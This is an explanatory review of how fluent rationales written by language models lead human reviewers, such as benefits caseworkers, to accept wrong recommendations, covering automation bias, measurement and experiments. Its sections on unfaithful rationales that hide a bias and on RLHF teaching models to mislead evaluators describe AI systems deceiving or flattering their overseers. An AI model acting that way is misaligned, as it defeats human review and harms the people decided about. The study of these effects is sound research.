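# Fluent Model-Written Rationales and Overreliance by Human Reviewers

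## What human review is meant to catch, and how overreliance is counted

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. Some of the earliest work on it came from cockpits and control rooms. It is now a concern in offices too, because employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to propose decisions about people and write out the reasons. A staff member checks each proposal before it takes effect, and the organisation depends on that person to catch mistakes.

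In an invented example, a caseworker reviews a claim for a disability benefit. The file contains an application form and a doctor's letter, and the model's recommendation, "refuse", appears at the top of the screen. Below it, three tidy paragraphs cite the right regulation and give the model's reasons: the claimant can manage the condition with medication, the claimant walks to the shops, and the rules require a limitation lasting twelve months. The caseworker may accept the refusal, change it to an award or refer the file to a colleague. But on page two of the letter, the doctor reports that the medication has stopped working. The model left this out and the refusal is wrong, so whether the claimant gets the money depends on whether the caseworker reads that page.

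The *recommendation* is the outcome the system proposes. The *rationale* is the text a language model writes to justify it, whether or not that text reflects how the recommendation came about. The *reviewer* is the caseworker, who must accept or override the recommendation before it takes effect. An *override* is any decision that departs from the recommendation. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is overriding a right one. A reviewer who avoids both has *discernment*, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which is different from a general readiness to accept.

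Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Inaccuracy is easier to score, because judging unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The refusal above contradicts the medical evidence, so it is wrong by the agency's own rules.

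The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned in a briefing on human oversight that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. A caseworker can open the file, tick the box and sign, yet work in a way that would never change a wrong recommendation. This is *perfunctory review*, and it leaves the same paperwork as careful review.

### Persuasive and faithful rationales

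The three paragraphs in the claimant's file are an argument for "refuse", but a reader can easily mistake them for an account of how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the usual terms. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the model's reasoning. It can be either one without the other. They imagine a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model was correct.

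In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either case. The rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval described the same ratio as tolerable because the applicant was creditworthy. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, but a reviewer who sees only one of the two files can't notice it because each rationale holds up when read alone.

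Many recent models also write out a long passage of working before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence against treating this passage as a true record of how the model reached its answer. The passage often reads like a logical derivation but can omit factors that decided the answer. This is hard to check for a given model because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of those tests can vary across tasks and models.

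An unfaithful rationale can still help a reviewer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system works, but users would still do better with them because they look sillier when the answer is wrong. A reviewer therefore needs the rationales for wrong recommendations to look worse than the rationales for right ones. The model in the claimant's file writes equally good English either way, so any difference would have to be in the content.

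A recommendation can also be right while its stated reasons are wrong, and wrong reasons cause their own problems. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions by language models, found disparities between neighbourhoods in the stated grounds for denial as well as in the decisions. Rejected applicants have to address those grounds when they apply again. The usual measures of reliance don't capture this because they are based only on the outcome.

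### Automation bias

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described *automation bias*, people's tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. The bias produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Accepting the wrong refusal would be an error of commission.

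*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that separates the benefits of an aid from its harms. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task in which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid was right on 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

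With the aid, students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 without it. The improvement came from the events on which the aid was right. Students with the aid did worse on the events where they were supposed to be the backup. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

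People behave similarly in simulated process control. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier studies in which people supervised a space capsule's life-support system with a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on it, depending on the study. Most of them had not properly checked the diagnosis against the available readings. This suggests that the main problem was failing to check the readings rather than misjudging them, although the paper's second experiment indicated that some people do look at the readings and then discount them, or look without taking them in. The paper also describes an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Compared with having no aid, accurate advice improved the pilots' decisions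 and inaccurate advice worsened them. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only reported where the ice was.

Expertise does not remove the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it, but they may reduce it. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about these specific errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training.

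How far this applies to the benefits office is less clear. The students had gauges that were never wrong and could be checked at a glance, while a caseworker has to read and interpret a doctor's letter. The simulator's aid also gave short directives, whereas a language model gives several paragraphs of reasons, which might expose a bad recommendation or make it easier to accept.

### The measures

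To measure the effect of rationales, an experimenter needs a comparison group of reviewers who see the recommendation without a rationale. This is the *recommendation-only condition*. The experimenter computes two rates for each group. The *right-acceptance rate* is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers accept, and the *wrong-acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect recommendations that they accept. An ideal reviewer would have a right-acceptance rate of 100% and a wrong-acceptance rate of 0%.

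A simple measure of discernment is the percentage of right answers a reviewer accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one who flips a coin scores 50 − 50 = 0 on average.

A second approach comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound the recommendation is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but there is scatter, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, which the basic version of the theory takes to be equally wide. The reviewer accepts whenever the impression is better than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision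 Making* (2019) defines it. The criterion, written c, locates the cut-off:

d′ = z(right-acceptance rate) − z(wrong-acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(right-acceptance rate) + z(wrong-acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A criterion of zero means the reviewer favors neither accepting nor rejecting, and a more negative criterion means the reviewer accepts more readily. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a commercial test of skill with AI. Their paper, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, counts errors caught and correct statements wrongly changed, which gives the same d′ but a criterion with the opposite sign.

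We use two numbers because acceptance can rise for two reasons. A rationale may help the reviewer see which recommendations are sound, which moves the curves further apart and raises d′. Or it may just make everything look more acceptable, which moves the cut-off. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction using a different method. It separates how often a person follows the recommendation from how well the person tells cases apart, and calculates the loss in performance due to each.

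### A worked example with 1,000 files

In an invented example, an office handles 1,000 files, each with two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. The model's recommendations are right for 90% of the files. Without rationales, reviewers accept 85% of the right recommendations and 55% of the wrong ones. With rationales, they accept 93% and 68%.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
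|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 900) | 765 | 837 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 135 | 63 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 100) | 55 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 32 |
| Final errors | 190 | 131 |
| All recommendations accepted | 82% | 90.5% |
| Right-acceptance minus wrong-acceptance | 30 points | 25 points |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Criterion c | −0.58 | −0.97 |

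With rationales, final errors fall from 190 to 131, entirely because reviewers make 72 fewer needless overrides. But reviewers are there to stop wrong recommendations, and they now let through 68 of them, up from 55. Rationales can therefore improve average accuracy while making reviewers worse at catching wrong recommendations, and a manager who looked only at final errors would miss this.

The improvement also depends on the model being right most of the time. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, rationales remove 0.08p errors per file, because right-acceptance rises by 8 points, and add 0.13(1 − p), because wrong-acceptance rises by 13. These balance at p = 0.13/0.21, or about 62%, and below that total errors rise as well. At 50% accuracy they would rise from 350 to 375. This holds the acceptance rates fixed, though real reviewers would presumably grow warier of a model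 that was wrong half the time. Experimenters often make half of the recommendations wrong to have enough errors to study, so reviewer behaviour that looks beneficial in an office can look harmful in a laboratory.

In this example, the simple difference falls from 30 points to 25, while d′, the other measure of discernment, rises slightly. This happens because, for a fixed d′, the gap between the two rates is widest when the reviewer has no leaning toward accepting or rejecting, and it narrows as both rates approach 100%. If the rationales had moved only the criterion and left d′ at 0.91, a right-acceptance rate of 93% would have come with a wrong-acceptance rate of about 71%, slightly higher than the invented reviewers' 68%. On the signal-detection account, the reviewers have become marginally better at telling files apart, but so much readier to accept that the gap still narrows. d′ is only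 as good as its assumption about bell curves, which the simple difference does not make. When the question is how many wrong decisions get through review, it is safest to report the wrong-acceptance rate itself.

### What agreement, trust and accuracy leave out

An office rarely knows its wrong-acceptance rate, but it does know how often its reviewers accept recommendations. A close match between that overall acceptance rate and the model's accuracy is little evidence that reviewers are catching errors. In the example, reviewers who see rationales accept 90.5% of recommendations from a model that is right 90% of the time, but they accept 68 of the wrong recommendations and reject 63 of the right ones.

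*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement also does not distinguish people who defer to the machine from people who would have reached the same answer on their own. Experimenters can separate them with *commit-first review*, in which the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the recommendation. They can then count how often the reviewer switches. Most of the 22 experiments surveyed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) use some version of this two-step design.

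Suppose the caseworker had already decided to refuse the claim before seeing the model's wrong recommendation to refuse it. Raees and Papangelis note that the traditional method counts this as overreliance. A newer method from Max Schemmer and colleagues counts only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. It excludes this case because there is no evidence that the advice influenced the decision. The newer method is better for studying influence, but the traditional one seems right for judging a safeguard, because the claimant loses the money either way. The recommendation-only condition also corrects much of the traditional method's defect, since people who would have agreed anyway are in both groups.

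Asking people whether they trust the system is also a poor way to measure overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior, not a feeling or attitude, and people may rely on a system they doubt simply to save time. Judging by their stated opinions, the students in Skitka's study trusted the aid too little. They guessed on average that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

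Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with ratings of helpfulness. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, and the others saw it with different kinds of text. One-sided explanations, written afterwards to defend the answer, got the best ratings, with participants calling them helpful in 83% of cases. The group that saw these explanations also accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, more than any other group.

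Their results also show how little overall accuracy says by itself. Two of the groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and the model's working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

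In a *two-sided rationale* the model argues both for and against its own recommendation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this kind of rationale improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not really support "only". The gap between the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers was 21.0 points with the model's working, 20.8 with the two-sided rationale and 6.2 with the answer alone, and d′ was about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.16 respectively. People were readier to accept answers shown with the working (criterion −0.39) than with the two-sided rationale (−0.19), so someone worried about wrong answers getting through would still prefer the two-sided version. But each group contributed only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference between groups in the rate of accepting them could easily be chance.

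Accuracy is nonetheless the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis surveyed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance.

Accuracy can even reward perfunctory review. In the 1,000-file example, a reviewer who accepted every recommendation unread would finish with 100 errors. That beats 131 and 190, and it catches nothing. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off which explains why. In simplified form, a reviewer should override when the evidence of an error exceeds

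(share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless override ÷ cost of a missed error)

With 90% of recommendations right and both errors equally harmful, this comes to nine, so the reviewer should override only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear in a wrong file as in a right one. If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a needless override, the threshold drops to one. Peh and colleagues therefore describe overreliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes, which makes it a property of a reviewer's policy rather than of any single decision. In the example, rationales prevent 72 needless overrides but add 13 missed errors, so they do net harm if a missed error is more than about five and a half times as harmful as a needless override. It may well be that harmful when it leaves an entitled claimant without income. The office has to decide how to weight the two errors,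 which count equally in an accuracy figure.

### Finding the wrong recommendations

All these measures require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know because they chose the cases, but a benefits office usually doesn't. It sees only that overrides have dropped from 18% of files to 9.5%, which could mean that reviewing has improved or worsened. To find out, the office can run a *planted-error test*, in which it puts recommendations it knows are wrong into a reviewer's caseload and measures how many the reviewer catches. Skitka's six wrong directives were such a test, and Ibrahim and colleagues propose studies with planted errors to distinguish reliance on quality from reliance on fluent prose.

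Small numbers are the main difficulty. A caseworker who accepts five of ten planted errors could have a true wrong-acceptance rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If a caseworker catches all ten, d′ can't be calculated, because the wrong-acceptance rate is 0% and z of 0% is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds one half to the count of errors caught and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. Pooling results across caseworkers helps more. Twenty caseworkers with ten planted errors each provide 200 cases, enough to estimate the office's overall rate to within about seven percentage points if the caseworkers are much alike, but individual rates would remain less certain.

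## Why fluent reasons win acceptance

A planted-error test measures how many wrong recommendations a caseworker accepts, but it doesn't show why. The cause determines which remedies could work. Rougher prose should help if the caseworker accepts the wrong refusal because the three paragraphs read so well. It won't help if the caseworker accepts the refusal because the doctor's letter takes ten minutes to read, though a link to the right page might. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several causes, and more than one can operate at once.

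### Ease of reading

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true when it is easy to read. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance would predict.

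In the benefits office, this effect would make caseworkers more willing to accept any well-written recommendation, right or wrong. It would shift their criterion (c) without changing how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d′).

There is less direct evidence about text from language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) mentions fluency as a shortcut that people may use when they don't engage with an explanation, but its experiment did not vary fluency. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked a second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and told models to argue that it was definitely correct. Paid raters scored how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. The average score rose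 from 2.96 to 3.53 with arguments from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, but by only 0.06 with Claude and 0.10 with ChatGPT.

The raters also gave GPT-4's arguments the highest score for fluency, 4.85, which fits the idea that fluency persuades. But those arguments also scored highest for factual correctness, and the answers GPT-4 defended started from a lower rating, so their ratings had more room to rise. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to keep the reasons fixed and vary only the prose. Ajwani and colleagues included no arguments for right answers, so their results do not show whether the raters could tell right answers from wrong ones.

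### The form of a reason

A reason may persuade just by looking like a reason. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had an experimenter approach people at a university photocopier and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). These shares of people agreed:

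| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Popular accounts often leave out the large-favour result. The small-favour result rests on very few people. With 15 in each group, the difference between 60% and 93% is five people.

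The results suggest that empty rationales would get reviewers to accept routine decisions quickly, but would fail when the reviewers have something to lose. If a benefit is wrongly refused, the claimant bears the serious loss. The caseworker can accept the refusal with one click, so doing so may feel like a small favour.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People reported similar trust with empty and real explanations. But with about ten people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. It also measured trust, which can differ from whether people accept a recommendation.

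In a larger experiment, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with only the phrase, and most confident in those with long explanations.

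The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. In a companion experiment with the models' default explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

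Longer explanations seem only to have made people readier to accept the answers. Ease of reading alone can't easily account for this, because 115 words take more effort to read than nine. But these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, where people also had to pick an answer themselves, they followed the model in 82% of cases and were right only 33% of the time when they didn't. They had nothing like a doctor's letter to check against, so the experiment shows how explanations affect people who can't verify them.

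### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how things work. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because writing the explanations exposed gaps people had not noticed.

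A caseworker who has read three orderly paragraphs may similarly feel they know the claim and stop examining it. If so, asking the caseworker to set out the medical evidence without looking at the rationale should reduce that confidence. Extending Rozenblit and Keil's finding to this case is conjecture, because they studied what people believed about familiar objects, not the effect of reading someone else's argument.

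Studies of tools that explain AI models have had mixed results. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) attribute people's poor use of these tools to settling for "good enough" understanding, and they found that interactive features, which designers often add to encourage careful thinking, did not help. von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of an AI's predictions gave people a more accurate sense of their own ability at the task, mainly by reducing overconfidence when the AI's logic differed from their own. A rationale that repeats the caseworker's own reasoning would not have this effect.

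### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice, whereas the accounts so far treat it as a kind of mental slip. In their view, a person weighs the effort and likely benefit of doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer or simply accepting it. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes verifying easy enough to be worth doing. They argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

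Checking pays when

(chance the recommendation is wrong) × (chance that checking exposes the error) × (value of catching it) > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and the caseworker considers catching an error worth 60 minutes of work. The expected benefit of checking a file is 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. If reading the file takes ten minutes, checking isn't worth the time. Checking becomes worthwhile if the rationale links each of its grounds to a line in the doctor's letter and this cuts the check to three minutes without missing more errors.

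If a rationale merely sounds convincing, checking still requires the full ten-minute reading. The rationale may also lower the caseworker's estimate of the chance of error. At 5%, the expected benefit of checking drops to 2.4 minutes, and even the three-minute check is no longer worthwhile. If catching the error is worth 200 minutes to the claimant, an 8% chance of error gives an expected benefit of 16 minutes, which makes the full reading worthwhile. An office can narrow this gap between caseworker and claimant by allowing more time per file or rewarding caught errors.

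Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and those that were easier to follow reduced it more. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

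Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this purpose. They compare verifying an answer to checking a solution to an NP-complete problem, which is quick even though finding the solution may take an impractically long time. Similarly, a person can check a highlighted route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. But a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction of reoffending doesn't let a person check whether the prediction is correct.

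Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let a person verify the AI's answer, and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five tests with verifiable explanations. Of the other 24 tests, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three the team did just as well without the explanation, using only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves after the results were known, and they describe it as a matter of degree, so some classifications could be contested.

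Checking an explanation may also fail to settle whether the answer is right. As Fok and Weld note, a highlighted route that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. The benefits office has the reverse problem, because a rationale may quote page one of the doctor's letter accurately and leave out page two. The caseworker could verify every quotation and still accept an incorrect refusal. Links to evidence make it easier to check what the model included, but finding an omission may still require reading the file.

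### A reviewer with limited attention

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt formally model costly attention in *Beyond the Black Box*. Their reviewer is fully rational and knows how reliable the machine is on average. The machine is either good and always right, or poor and right half the time. A good machine gives a good explanation with probability ξ, and a poor machine does so with probability 1 − ξ. At ξ = 0.5 explanations carry no information, and at ξ = 1 they reveal whether the machine is good or poor. The reviewer sees the recommendation and explanation, updates their estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right, and studies the case only if enough doubt remains to justify the effort.

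In an invented application with 1,000 files, the two possible outcomes are equally common, the machine is good for 80% of files (so 90% of recommendations are right), and ξ is also 0.8. The cost of attention is such that the reviewer studies a file only when less than 95% sure, and decides 95% of the studied files correctly. Without explanations, the reviewer is 90% sure of every recommendation and so studies them all. With explanations, 680 files have good ones, and those recommendations are right 97% of the time, so the reviewer accepts them unread. The other 320 have poor explanations and are right only 75% of the time. Putting these numbers into the model gives:

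| | No explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Files the reviewer studies | 1,000 | 320 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 100) | 47 | 32 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | 3 | 4 |

So the reviewer checks far fewer files, yet overreliance falls. The model therefore does not prove that explanations make rational people overrely. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that weakly informative explanations save effort without changing errors, which in this example holds up to a ξ of about 0.69. More informative explanations reduce overreliance and raise accuracy, but they also increase underreliance, because poor explanations make the reviewer doubt some correct recommendations.

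The reviewer's work also doesn't always get lighter. In the example, total effort falls by only about 8%, because the 320 doubtful files need much more attention than an average file did before. For a reviewer who finds close attention more taxing, and so stops at 92% certainty, total effort roughly doubles. Boyacı and colleagues warn that explanations can add to the burden just when a reviewer is short of time, faces a complex task and doubts the machine.

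The good news depends on good explanations coming more often from good machines, and on the reviewer knowing how much more often. With language models, this may not hold. Suppose a language model writes a good-looking rationale for each of the 1,000 files, and the reviewer still believes that such rationales signal 97% accuracy. The reviewer then accepts every recommendation without studying the files, including the 100 that are wrong. A reviewer who realised that the rationales carry no information about which recommendations are right would go back to studying every file.

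### Training on human approval

Developers may also train models to write convincing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards convincing errors if raters approve of them.

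Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes and the passage to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The models barely got more accurate with RLHF, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong outputs:

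| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators still used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they were not putting in less effort. But the wrong arguments had become more consistent and the invented evidence more believable.

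This is weaker evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could score answers only by how they sounded. The language model saw a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, which left it little chance to learn to be correct, though it could still learn to sound correct. In the programming task, the problem descriptions also exceeded the model's input limit in about a third of cases.

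Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for one of the three conditions, the one with general chatbot preferences, and also used a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer grew at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the truncated passages but kept the newer model, it learned little, but the reward still did not rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the original acceptance figures still show how those particular models affected people, but the figures no longer support a claim about normal RLHF. They describe a model that was trained without the facts by a judge who also lacked them. An office could still recreate those conditions by having staff rate rationales without opening the files.

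Later work gives the general concern a firmer theoretical basis but mixed experimental support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, training makes models agree more often with what a user already believes if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers. The same applies to other features, such as a confident tone, if raters favor them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the conflicting findings to measurement. Researchers often measure how often a model changes its answer under pressure, but this depends on both the strength of the pressure and how firmly the model held its original answer.

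Persuasion experiments are no more conclusive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a model on examples of persuasive text increased its effect on people's attitudes by a modest 0.30 standard deviations, and that further training on preferences added nothing. But the study measured attitude change, and a model could get better at hiding errors without getting better at changing attitudes.

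### Where the predictions differ

Each cause implies a different way to lower the wrong-acceptance rate, and a different effect on right recommendations:

| Proposed cause | What should lower the wrong-acceptance rate | Effect on the right-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Giving the same reasons in rougher prose | Falls too |
| Form of a reason | Removing the rationale, but not replacing it with an empty one | Falls too |
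| Feeling of understanding | Making the reviewer set out the evidence unaided | Unclear |
| Cost of checking | Making evidence quicker to find, or errors costlier to the reviewer | Holds steady or rises |
| Training on approval | Rewarding correctness in training instead of approval | Holds steady |

The most informative experiment would compare a genuine rationale with an equally long and polished one that gives no real grounds. If both raise acceptance equally, reviewers are responding to form or fluency. If only the genuine rationale raises acceptance, its content matters, and the experimenter can check whether it raises acceptance of correct recommendations more than of wrong ones.

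If reviewers accept fluent reasons because checking takes effort, they should check more when an error would harm them more. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz's results for large favours fit this prediction. The effect of easy reading should depend less on the stakes if readers don't notice it. If the difficulty of checking is the main obstacle, sources should help, and Kim and colleagues found less reliance on wrong answers when sources were present. Commit-first review targets the influence of the rationale itself, since reviewers reach a judgment before reading it.

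In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance. Participants looked for shortest paths in networks or corrected short texts, and received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. The result is harder to explain by the effort of checking alone, because a full explanation leaves the reader less to work out and so should work better. A partial one may help because it makes the reader notice what is missing.

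## Experiments with lay participants

Before chatbots became common, researchers had already seen explanations make people accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best human-AI team. In that situation, people can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

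Later experiments address the same question for text from language models. In most, people recruited online complete a series of short tasks with advice that the experimenters know to be right or wrong.

### Hard questions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants then repeated the questions using follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong, and changed only three of 47 answers.

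The main experiment had 308 American participants. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether three links to sources followed it. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once (a 2×2×2 design). To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why those answers were correct. They preregistered the experiment, recording its design and planned analysis before collecting data.

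| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Had a follow-up question (right answers) | Had a follow-up question (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Even without an explanation, people accepted more of the wrong answers than the right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions on which most people's hunches were wrong. They tried 32 questions on a separate group of 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly.

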